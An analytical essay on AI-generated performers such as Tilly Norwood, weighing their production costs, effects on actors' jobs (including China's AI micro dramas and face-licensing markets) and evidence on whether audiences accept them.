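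In autumn 2025, Google was charging $0.40 a second for Veo 3 video with sound. At that rate, an eight-second clip for the generated version costs $3.20. If an operator earning $50 an hour spends five minutes on each attempt, writing the prompt, waiting and judging the result, that adds $4.17. Each attempt then costs about $7.37, whether or not the clip is usable. Eight usable clips make 64 seconds of video.

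| Attempts per usable clip | Video | Operator's time | Total | Per usable second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $128 | $167 | $295 | $4.60 |
| 10 | $256 | $333 | $589 | $9.21 |
| 25 | $640 | $833 | $1,473 | $23.02 |
| 50 | $1,280 | $1,667 | $2,947 | $46.04 |

Generating a clip costs the same as hiring an actor at about 26 attempts per clip. An operator who accepts the fifth attempt saves more than 80%, close to the company's advertised figures. Getting a particular look of doubt on a specific word could easily cost more than the actor's fee. Even if the software were free, the total would fall by only 43%, because more than half the cost is the operator's time.

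The calculation leaves out the crew, which usually costs far more than a minor actor. A producer who puts a generated figure in an ordinary live-action scene still pays for the crew, and also for someone to fit the figure into the shot. If software generates the whole scene, the producer no longer pays for the crew or the set either. Producers therefore have little financial reason to replace one minor actor in a conventional film, but a much stronger one to replace the entire shoot.

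At $50 an hour, a month of full-time work on the July sketch would cost about $8,000, or $67 for each of its 120 seconds, nearly three times the actor's rate in the example. But the sketch had 16 characters, and hiring 16 actors for one day at the American minimum would have cost about $25,000, excluding camera rental. The generated version was probably much cheaper, even though Van der Velden worked on it slowly.

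### Good enough for which roles

Whether a generated figure is good enough depends on how closely viewers will look at it. A lead actor has to hold attention for 90 minutes, often in close-up. The film-maker Jeff Most told Pierrepont that "screen acting lives in the eyes" and that a digital actor cannot replicate what actors add to the written word. Guy Ronen, chief operating officer of the AI start-up Arcana Labs, told TheWrap in March 2026 that the nuances of a live-action performance were still a challenge for the technology. His view is more credible than most because his company would benefit from saying the opposite.

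The technology was also improving quickly. TheWrap mentions a clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise in a fist fight, which a user made with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. It was realistic enough that studios sent cease-and-desist orders. A fight is easier to generate convincingly than a conversation, though, because viewers watch the movement and have little time to study a face.

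The producer Charlie Fink told Michigan Public in 2025 that he expected "a ton of synthetic actors" but did not think they would work in "top shelf movies". According to the same report, background and voice actors are more vulnerable than stars. That seems right, because a star's name sells tickets and few people choose a film for its background actors.

### What the company says in its defence

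Van der Velden says nobody has lost a job to Tilly Norwood. RightsTech's *Tilly Norwood Creator on Hollywood Backlash, Creating Jobs and Full AI Movies* summarises her argument that creating the character took a great deal of human artistry, though of a different kind. She told The Ankler that she had turned down an offer for the character to star in a feature film with real actors. If the offer was genuine, refusing it kept a leading role open for a person.

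No outside production is known to have cast the character in place of an actor, so Van der Velden's claim is probably true of film and television roles. It is less clearly true of her own sketch. She had spent years making comedy with human performers, and when the sketch came out she told Broadcast International that AI let her film in one day what used to take three. A few actors lost a short job if she would otherwise have made a similar sketch with a small cast, but not if she would have made nothing.

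Her promise also leaves out a large part of the business, since it covers only roles in traditional film and television. Particle6's website offers companies AI avatars for marketing and internal communications, with "no filming required". Presenters in corporate videos are often actors who need the money between other jobs, and a company that buys an avatar may well have hired one of them before.

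The other half of the defence is that Particle6 creates work. In December 2025, Xicoia listed nine new positions in writing, production, growth and AI development, according to The Express Tribune's *Xicoia expands Tilly-verse with new creative roles as AI entertainment ambitions grow* (2025). Digital Watch's *Tilly Norwood creator accelerates AI-first entertainment push* mentions openings in comedy writing and social media, and one for an "AI wizard-in-chief". In March 2026, Particle6's first executive creative director began recruiting designers, editors and advertising directors, according to Broadcast's *The AI production company behind virtual character Tilly Norwood*. In August, Xicoia advertised a product manager job at £60,000 a year (*Product Manager*, 2026).

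These are real jobs, and some suit people from film and television. But an extra who loses ten days' work a year is unlikely to become a product manager. However, Van der Velden told CBS News in July 2026 (*Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*) that her small team had grown sixfold since she committed to AI, and that the new staff included actors. On 1 December she told Creamer that it had grown sixfold "in just over a year". Between those two statements, she spoke in Zurich of eightfold growth. She may have been counting from different dates, and without a starting number the multiples don't show how many jobs were added. Sixfold growth from five people, for example, would add 25 jobs.

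Jeremiah Krage, the new head of character, is the company's best example of a performer who has gained from AI. He played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies* and has worked as a puppeteer and motion-capture performer. Before joining the staff, he helped develop the interactive Tilly Norwood's voice and conversational style. "Good AI characters need more performance skill, not less," he told Creamer. His experience shows that a performer's skills can transfer to this work. But one head of character can shape many characters, so the company will need far fewer performers like him than a casting director would.

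Van der Velden's strongest argument is that using AI for expensive shots could give actors work in films that would otherwise never start. She told The Ankler that some films are missing 20 or 30 per cent of their budget. If a film had £750,000 of the £1 million it needed, and generated landscapes saved the other £250,000, it could go ahead and employ all its actors in roles that would not otherwise exist.

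Once financiers know that software can save £250,000, they may offer only £750,000 to a producer who could previously have raised the full £1 million. Her own commercial chief had said in July 2025 that producers already faced demands to cut budgets by 25%. AI helps producers cope with such cuts, but it may also encourage financiers to make more of them.

### A history series without a costumed cast

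*Straten van Toen* (Streets of the Past) is the company's clearest case of possible new work. The History Channel in the Netherlands ordered ten short episodes in which Corjan Mol, a historical investigator and reality television star, visits a modern street and then steps into an AI-made scene of its past. According to Televisual's *Hearst Networks orders Particle6 AI history series*, Particle6 used paintings, engravings and photographs to make the scenes, which include both historical and invented characters. One episode features the world's first stock exchange, in seventeenth-century Amsterdam. Mol presents every episode in person and takes cameo roles in the historical scenes.

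TVBEurope's *The History Channel Netherlands commissions AI-led time travel series* quotes Sam Pearson, who commissioned the series for Hearst Networks, as saying that AI made possible things that were "previously impossible". He presumably meant unaffordable, since film-makers have rebuilt old Amsterdam with sets and costumes before. A short-form series could hardly have afforded a crowded trading floor, so most of the generated merchants probably didn't replace human performers.

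But history programmes have long hired a few actors in period dress to walk through a doorway or sign a letter. If Hearst would have paid for two or three of them per episode, the series replaced 20 or 30 small acting jobs and also created hundreds of figures that no budget would have covered. The series could therefore be partly new work and partly replacement. Hearst's budgets for similar programmes would show the proportions.

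### Extras and advertisements

Background performers, or extras, fill a restaurant or a street behind the main actors. They are easier to replace than the day player in the cost example, because generating a hundred people costs about the same as generating one. The union minimum for an extra was $224 a day until June 2026, or $280 with the same 25% added, so a hundred extras cost $28,000 a day. Four generated crowd clips, with 50 attempts at each, would cost about $1,470.

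In October 2025, the businessman Kevin O'Leary said that producers could replace background actors with "100 Norwell Tillies" (he meant Tilly Norwood) and nobody would know the difference, according to Wikipedia's article on the character. His economic reasoning was sound for a distant crowd, but extras who walk past the lead actor or react to her are harder to replace because their movements have to fit the live shot.

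Film-makers were saving money on crowds long before generative AI. *Gladiator* (2000) filled much of the Colosseum with computer-made spectators. Generating a crowd with AI today may therefore take work from visual effects artists rather than extras, who lost that work years ago. The bigger change is that small productions, which used to hire twenty people for a café scene, can now afford the technique.

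Advertising is also exposed, because performances are short, the product is often the centre of attention, and a brand may want dozens of versions for different countries. In March 2025 the clothing chain H&M said it would make digital twins of models, as Broadcast International noted. Unlike a wholly synthetic character, a digital twin is based on a real person who can be paid. Van der Velden told The Ankler that a busy actor could now appear in a commercial while shooting two films, and so earn more. But that job may otherwise have gone to another actor, so even without wholly synthetic characters, twins could concentrate work among people who already have plenty of it.

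### What the job figures can and cannot show

The Ankler reported in November 2025 that Los Angeles had lost 41,000 entertainment jobs in two years. Most of the losses began too early to blame on AI. Hollywood had been shrinking for some time when Veo 3, one of the first widely available generators to produce speech along with the picture, came out in May 2025. The American channel FX counted 599 scripted series in 2022 and 516 in 2023, as streaming companies cut spending. The strikes of 2023 stopped much of the remaining work, and other states and countries kept drawing productions away with tax incentives. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in the Los Angeles area, recorded 5.6% fewer shooting days in 2024 than in 2023, even though the strikes were over.

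AI may still have eliminated some jobs, particularly in concept art, effects and voice work. A total for the whole sector can't separate those losses from the rest.

A 2024 forecast by the consultancy CVL Economics, still in circulation, predicted that generative AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate a little over 20% of American film, television and animation jobs by 2026. Michigan Public pointed out that the forecast did not cover actors specifically. It was based on a survey of business leaders' expectations, and "consolidate" could include merging two jobs into one. With 2026 nearly over, the forecast is best read as a record of what executives expected before they had used the tools much, not as a count of jobs lost.

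Two studies in 2025 examined AI's effect on employment more broadly. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole. Both results can be true, because a fall among young workers in a few occupations barely changes the national total. Neither study measured acting. Actors move between jobs that last a day or a week, so a decline in work would reduce their days worked and earnings before it appeared as unemployment.

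SAG-AFTRA could better measure whether generated characters replace actors, because producers report members' earnings for pension and health contributions. If the number of days extras worked fell faster on productions that used generated crowds than on similar productions that did not, AI would be a likely cause.

### Short dramas in China

The clearest evidence of replacement comes from China's micro dramas, which are serials made for phones, usually with dozens of very short episodes. *短剧演员，开始“卖脸”* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), cites a Chinese industry association's figures showing that platforms released about 128,000 micro dramas in the first quarter of 2026, of which AI generated about 122,000. *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI dramas a day in the first half of the year.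 There had been almost none a year earlier.

Most of the dramas in the share of more than 95% would never have been made if someone had needed to film them, so the figure does not mean that 95% of actors' jobs disappeared. Li and Li (2026), in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*, describe a hit monster thriller, *The Inverse Zone*, made by three people born after 2000. One of them said that small teams previously had little chance of making such a series in live action.

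Even so, Van der Velden's hope that growth will protect actors looks weak here. When software makes 95% of the output, the total has to grow twentyfold to keep the number of live-action dramas level. The available counts don't include the number of live-action dramas from a year earlier, but actors describe a steep fall. Oksana, a 26-year-old actor who had been working back-to-back jobs in China, said that many of the companies she knew had switched to AI and stopped filming people. They were replacing actors, since they still made the same kind of product.

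Wang Yuankai told The Paper a similar story. He took up short dramas in August 2025, usually playing a domineering boss or a father, and made twelve in about six months, including one whose 80 episodes he shot in four days. After the Chinese New Year holiday in early 2026, he lost most of his work to generated characters, and the few producers who still wanted him offered less than half his old fee, which he refused. Top performers on the leading platform still had several dramas a month, while the losses fell on actors like Wang, who had about a thousand followers.

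AI microdramas are spreading, and *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real* (Patton, 2026) describes companies outside China that make money from ones made with human help. To test the tools, Patton made a spoof of a television series for less than the union minimum for one extra (*We Made an 'Off Campus' Microdrama for $150 Using AI*, 2026). This was a journalist's test, not a commercial production, but a producer with a few thousand dollars could afford many such attempts.

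### Renting out a face

While Wang was looking for roles, people in his casting groups started asking to buy his face. AI dramas had reused the same few generated faces so often that viewers complained of physical revulsion, and the complaint trended online. Producers wanted new faces, and actors could supply them. An actor signs a licence and provides photographs or a short recording, and software generates the performance with the actor's appearance.

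The Paper found offers of 150 yuan for a year's use of a face and 500 yuan for lifetime use. Buyers offered Wang 400 yuan (about $60) for an ordinary drama and 1,500 yuan (about $225) for an expensive one. Li (2026), in *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, reports about 100 yuan for an ordinary person's face in one short video and listings of up to 10,000 yuan for professional actors, though listings don't show what buyers actually paid. People who had tried licensing their faces reported little financial gain, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026).

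The fee of 400 yuan for half an hour in front of a camera would be easier to defend as decent pay if actors could find other work the same day. Wang turned the money down because it was too little and he feared that each licence would leave fewer roles for actors. One actor's refusal doesn't change much, since a buyer can go to the next person in the group. Some of the sellers are not actors, which pushes the price down further.

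If actors followed Van der Velden's advice to license their own avatars, more of them would enter this market. A famous actor can set a price and limit how the avatar is used, but the Chinese prices suggest that for someone at Wang's level, a licence would replace only a small part of the income from the lost role. American actors may soon learn how much their own licences are worth. In November 2026, gen-ai.news' *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* reported that a micro drama start-up had licensed an actor's digital likeness to make new episodes without the actor on set.

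## Whether audiences accept generated performers

Cheap video saves a producer money only if people watch it. SAG-AFTRA said in September 2025 that audiences had shown no interest in computer-generated material. Six weeks later, Van der Velden told Variety that she didn't think people would "know the difference". Both claims could be true of the same person, who might fail to recognise a generated actor, enjoy the scene, and still refuse to buy a ticket after learning how the film was made.

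Four questions therefore need separate answers: whether viewers can tell that a performer is generated, whether they enjoy the work without knowing, whether they still enjoy it once they know, and whether they will pay for it. Van der Velden's case is strongest on whether viewers can tell, and the union's is strongest on whether they will pay.

### Whether viewers can tell

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On average, they had predicted a score of about 62%, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points.

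Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar overall result of 60% from 87 people who each judged 36 silent clips. Participants labelled 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from text as AI-generated, only slightly more than the 36% of real clips they mislabelled. They recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, a method Particle6 also used for *AI Commissioner*. However, those clips came from a different generator, so the method may not explain the difference. The study also used only six clips for each method, two of them film scenes.

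These tests provide little evidence about acting, because the clips were silent and lasted a few seconds. The pretest in *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* used a clip of a synthetic reporter, which is closer to Tilly Norwood's early monologues, and 82.7% of participants did not identify it as AI-generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which participants did worse than chance with still faces, judging generated White faces to be human more often than real ones.

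Van der Velden is probably right about short clips. A feature film is a much harder test, because viewers have 90 minutes to notice something wrong and they hear the character speak. In any case, most people who choose to see *Misaligned* will already know that Tilly Norwood is generated, because Van der Velden has made her famous for it.

### The same work with and without a label

The best way to measure how knowing that AI made a work affects people's response is to show them all the same work and tell only some of them. Bruen and Jeon (2025), in *What's Behind the Magic?*, tried this with a live dance. A professional dancer performed the same choreography four times in front of a screen on which petals, waves and stars moved with the dancer's breathing or position. A human technologist designed the visuals and sound for two performances and handed much of that work to AI, mainly ChatGPT,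 for the other two. For each version, one audience learned about the technology before the show and the other only after filling in a questionnaire.

People who saw the AI version without knowing it was AI rated the artistic merit of the visuals at 4.11 out of 5 on average, while those who knew, after a few minutes of explanation, gave 2.83. Those who knew also found the visuals more random (3.67 against 2.22).

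Explaining any technology in advance may account for some of this. Audiences for the version without AI found the visuals much more distracting if they had heard about them first (3.13 against 1.30). The researchers reported no significant change in artistic merit for that version, which suggests that the lower rating for artistic merit was specific to AI. But they didn't directly test whether the explanation affected one version more than the other.

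The study also had only 39 participants, in groups of eight to twelve. Everyone in a group saw the same performance, so a technical fault could have lowered all of their ratings, and the researchers mention some technical problems. They made about 120 statistical comparisons and reported no correction for making so many. About six would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, and they found 18, so at least one effect is probably real. However, the finding on artistic merit would not be significant after a strict correction. A human danced in every performance, so the study measured attitudes to AI scenery and sound more than to an AI performer.

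Larger experiments on writing had similar results. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, described by PsyPost, readers rated creative writing lower when they believed a machine had produced it. The ratings were still lower when researchers varied the style, the emotional tone and the species of the characters in the first five experiments. However, a University of Florida team reported in 2023 that labelling a script as AI-written might make no difference to viewers.

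People's opinions of AI art also don't always predict what they like when it is unlabelled. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analysed the responses of 11,123 people who judged whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures. The two most common favourites were both AI-generated, and even the respondents who rated AI art lowest picked AI-made favourites. People who loved an AI picture tended to think a human had made it. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art and presumably submitted good examples, so the result doesn't show how people respond to the average generated image.

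*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises another experiment, which is more relevant to screen acting. Researchers showed people real photographs and described some as AI-generated. When viewers believed a smile was fake, the usual emotional response largely disappeared from the early signals the researchers measured, while later activity linked to evaluation increased. If the same happens with moving faces, audiences might respond less to Tilly Norwood's smile even if it looked exactly like an actress's.

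The results for advertising conflict. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research company MediaScience found that an AI label had no significant effect on how much people liked a video advertisement or how well made they thought it was. The label increased awareness that AI was involved by 28% or 36%, depending on how long it stayed on screen, so some viewers may have missed it. Mobilocard's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026), a company blog post, gives a second-hand account of an experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University. The experiment measured clicks, which are closer to purchases than questionnaire answers are. Fully AI-generated advertisements attracted up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts, but clicks fell by 31.5% when the advertisements disclosed the use of AI.

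AI labels can attract attention even when they do not increase enjoyment. In the experiment with the synthetic reporter, a label made young TikTok users more willing to keep watching, which the researchers attributed to curiosity rather than a liking for AI. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement but lowered viewers' opinion of the quality.

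Knowing that a character is artificial doesn't always stop people from enjoying it. According to Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, people can feel they are hearing from someone they know even when they're aware the influencer isn't real. MediaCat's *Influencer study* reports an experiment in which cartoonish virtual influencers did as well as real people, while realistic ones did worse. This fits the success of Hatsune Miku, the singing cartoon, and is discouraging for a company that promises "hyperreal" stars. But the experiment measured attitudes to brands and intentions to buy, not whether people wanted to follow a character through a story.

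These results may not hold for film performances. Reality Bending has described an experiment closer to that case, in which people rate silent film clips, all made by humans, after being told either that a human made them or that AI did. Any difference in ratings would come from the label alone. A test of acting would also need dialogue, and ideally the same scene performed by an actress and by a generated character.

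### What the 56% figure measured

In March 2026 TheWrap reported that 56% of people thought AI actors would never be as good as human ones. The survey question was about quality, so the figure does not measure how many people oppose AI actors.

*2026 In the Frame* (2026), by the market research company National Research Group and TheWrap, includes a November 2025 survey of 3,500 American entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64. The survey asked when AI actors would be able to give a performance "comparable in quality to that of a human". Of the respondents, 56% answered "never", 25% expected it to happen at some point, 7% said that AI actors were already as good, and 12% didn't know.

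This was a forecast of how good AI actors will become, so it measures opposition only indirectly. A person could enjoy watching AI actors while thinking they will never match humans, or dread them becoming excellent. A better measure from the same survey showed higher opposition, with 64% saying it was unacceptable for AI to play a main character and 24% finding it acceptable.

Several surveys have asked more directly about watching generated performers. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) in the United States and YouGov (2025) in Great Britain both came within two weeks of the Zurich panel. YouGov (2026) later asked about advertisements.

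| Pollster and date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2–5 October 2025 | 1,106 US adult citizens | Would an AI-generated character in a live-action film "increase or decrease your interest in watching it"? | 53% decrease, 26% no change, 6% increase, 15% not sure |
| YouGov, 8 October 2025 | 5,382 adults in Great Britain | Would you be "more or less likely to watch" a live-action film if you knew an AI-generated actor played a character? | 60% less likely, including 44% much less likely |
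| NRG and TheWrap, November 2025 | 3,500 US consumers aged 13–64 | Would you be more or less interested in a movie if you found out AI had created it "in part"? | 36% less, 28% more, 36% no impact or no interest anyway |
| YouGov, 6–7 July 2026 | 2,012 UK adults | Is it acceptable for advertisements to use AI-generated actors for entertainment or storytelling? | 38% acceptable |

Opposition is clearly stronger when the question mentions an AI actor than when it mentions AI in general. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) similarly found that Americans were most uncomfortable with digital replicas and synthetic performers, while more were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI sound and visual effects. About a third were indifferent to each use. Interest in AI-written films and shows fell in every generation between May and November 2025,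 so greater familiarity with AI had not made people more accepting of it.

People seem to object much more to AI in film when a survey question mentions the actors who would lose their jobs. In the American YouGov survey, 75% objected to replacing all actors with AI-generated characters. Only 42% objected to a film in which AI made all the pictures and sound from a human writer's script, though such a film would also have no actors on screen.

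Audience opinion also doesn't protect the workers most at risk. Extras are among the easiest performers to replace, and in the NRG and TheWrap survey, 51% of respondents accepted AI-generated extras in crowd scenes, while 36% did not.

### What stated dislike can predict

YouGov told respondents that AI had generated the character, so their answers are evidence about films whose use of AI is public. They don't show how the same people would react to a figure they didn't realize was generated, and the experiment with the 50 pictures suggests that their reaction could be very different.

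A survey gives only a rough idea of sales, even for a film that discloses its use of AI. Someone who loses interest may still go with friends, and someone who says AI would put them off may never go to the cinema anyway. A film also doesn't need to appeal to a majority. If 6% of American adults would be more interested, that is about 16 million people, and selling tickets to a tenth of them could make a low-budget film profitable, though people who say a character would increase their interest may not pay to see it.

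The surveys are more useful for predicting the risk to a company that could cast a human instead. Far more people said a generated lead would put them off than said it would attract them, which matters to a studio choosing between the two. Advertisers face a similar risk, since 78% of Britons told YouGov in July 2026 that they would trust a brand less if it used AI-generated actors.

### Views, followers and plays

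*AI Commissioner*, Tilly Norwood's first sketch, reportedly had more than 700,000 views on YouTube by 2 October 2025. The character's Instagram account grew from just over 1,400 followers at the time of the Zurich uproar to 50,000 by 3 October. The sketch had been online for two months by then, so the uproar probably brought most of this audience.

Many of those viewers disliked Particle6's video. EMARKETER's *AI actress Tilly Norwood won’t be Hollywood’s next big star* found that commenters were mocking it. Stuart Heritage of The Guardian considered the sketch technically competent but "relentlessly unfunny to watch", and complained about wooden delivery and teeth that blurred into a white block. Reviewers at PC Gamer and The A.V. Club disliked the mouth movements.

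*Take the Lead* does not seem to have changed many critics' minds. In April 2026, the month after the song came out, Marie Claire noted that the character's performances had already received negative reviews and that AI-generated characters were still not very good at acting. Any view count for the song, like the sketch's, would be an unreliable measure of acceptance because it would include people who came to laugh.

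The Velvet Sundown is better evidence for Van der Velden because its listeners were not drawn by a famous AI experiment. The band's songs had about a million plays on Spotify in 2025 before the public learned that AI had generated them. Yves Bergquist, who researches AI and media at the University of Southern California, had dismissed the idea of AI actors partly because, he said, there were no successful AI musicians. Fiona Sturges of The Independent replied by citing The Velvet Sundown.

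A million Spotify plays is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Spotify can play a song automatically, many people listen while doing something else, and subscribers pay nothing extra to hear it. Watching a film takes far more attention, and viewers can see the performer's face.

Some AI acts have also found listeners after disclosing what they are. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Xania Monet, the AI-generated singer with a record deal, and Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached the Billboard charts. "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated country song, topped a Billboard chart in November 2025. That chart counted paid downloads, so some people paid for AI music, but so few listeners buy downloads now that a song can reach the top with modest sales. Michigan Public also reports that listeners liked AI music less and less, even as more of it appeared.

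### What audiences have paid to see

People readily pay for films that use AI around human performances. Duke University points out that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used Runway's software to automate rotoscoping, which separates a figure from its background frame by frame. The film largely escaped criticism for this, perhaps because few people had heard of generative AI when it came out. Ben Affleck said he used AI for "lots of things" in *Animals*, which Netflix released in October 2026, but was reluctant to say what they were.

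Films generated entirely by AI have done much worse. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the first fully AI-generated feature to reach Chinese cinemas, opened on 23 October 2026. It had a budget of $1.5 million and took about $180,000 in its first four days, according to *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office* (Chen, 2026) reports that by 29 October it had taken about $213,000 and only 0.2% of the available seats were full.

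Even on the lower budget figure, ticket sales came to 14% of the film's cost, before cinemas took their share. Chen puts the budget at tens of millions of yuan, which would make the loss larger. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) reports that the film earned less than its makers had paid to use the AI models.

The failure is consistent with the surveys, but it doesn't prove that the generated cast kept people away. One viewer complained to Chen about both a heavy "AI flavor" and a scattered, fragmented plot, and many films with human actors also fail because of a weak story. The low budget may not have been the problem either, because *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) contrasts the film with an animated one that cost $200 and became a hit in China. Somebody would have to release comparable films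 with human and generated actors to separate the effect of the cast from that of the script.

Price doesn't fully explain audiences' reactions either. That same week, xAI's video generator Grok Imagine released the first seven minutes of a series based on *The Odyssey* on X. Chen reports that it also had a disappointing reception.

AI has been far more successful in China's micro dramas, where AI-made serials accounted for more than 95% of releases in early 2026 and included some hits. But software can produce thousands of serials that hardly anybody watches, so that share doesn't measure popularity. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public generally accepts AI in short films but is "highly skeptical" of it in major features. He thought audiences would want an AI feature to match the quality of *Avatar* before they paid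 to see it in a cinema, and that such films might do better on streaming services. This seems plausible, because people can abandon a bad episode on their phone after a minute but have to buy a cinema ticket before finding out whether the film is any good.

*Misaligned* has not faced any of these tests. ABC11's *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) reported that the film was in early development when Particle6 announced it in July 2026, and the company's website still lists it as in development. Tilly Norwood's fame could attract people who had never heard of *Sanxingdui*, but much of that fame came from a controversy, and people who followed it may not pay to see the film.
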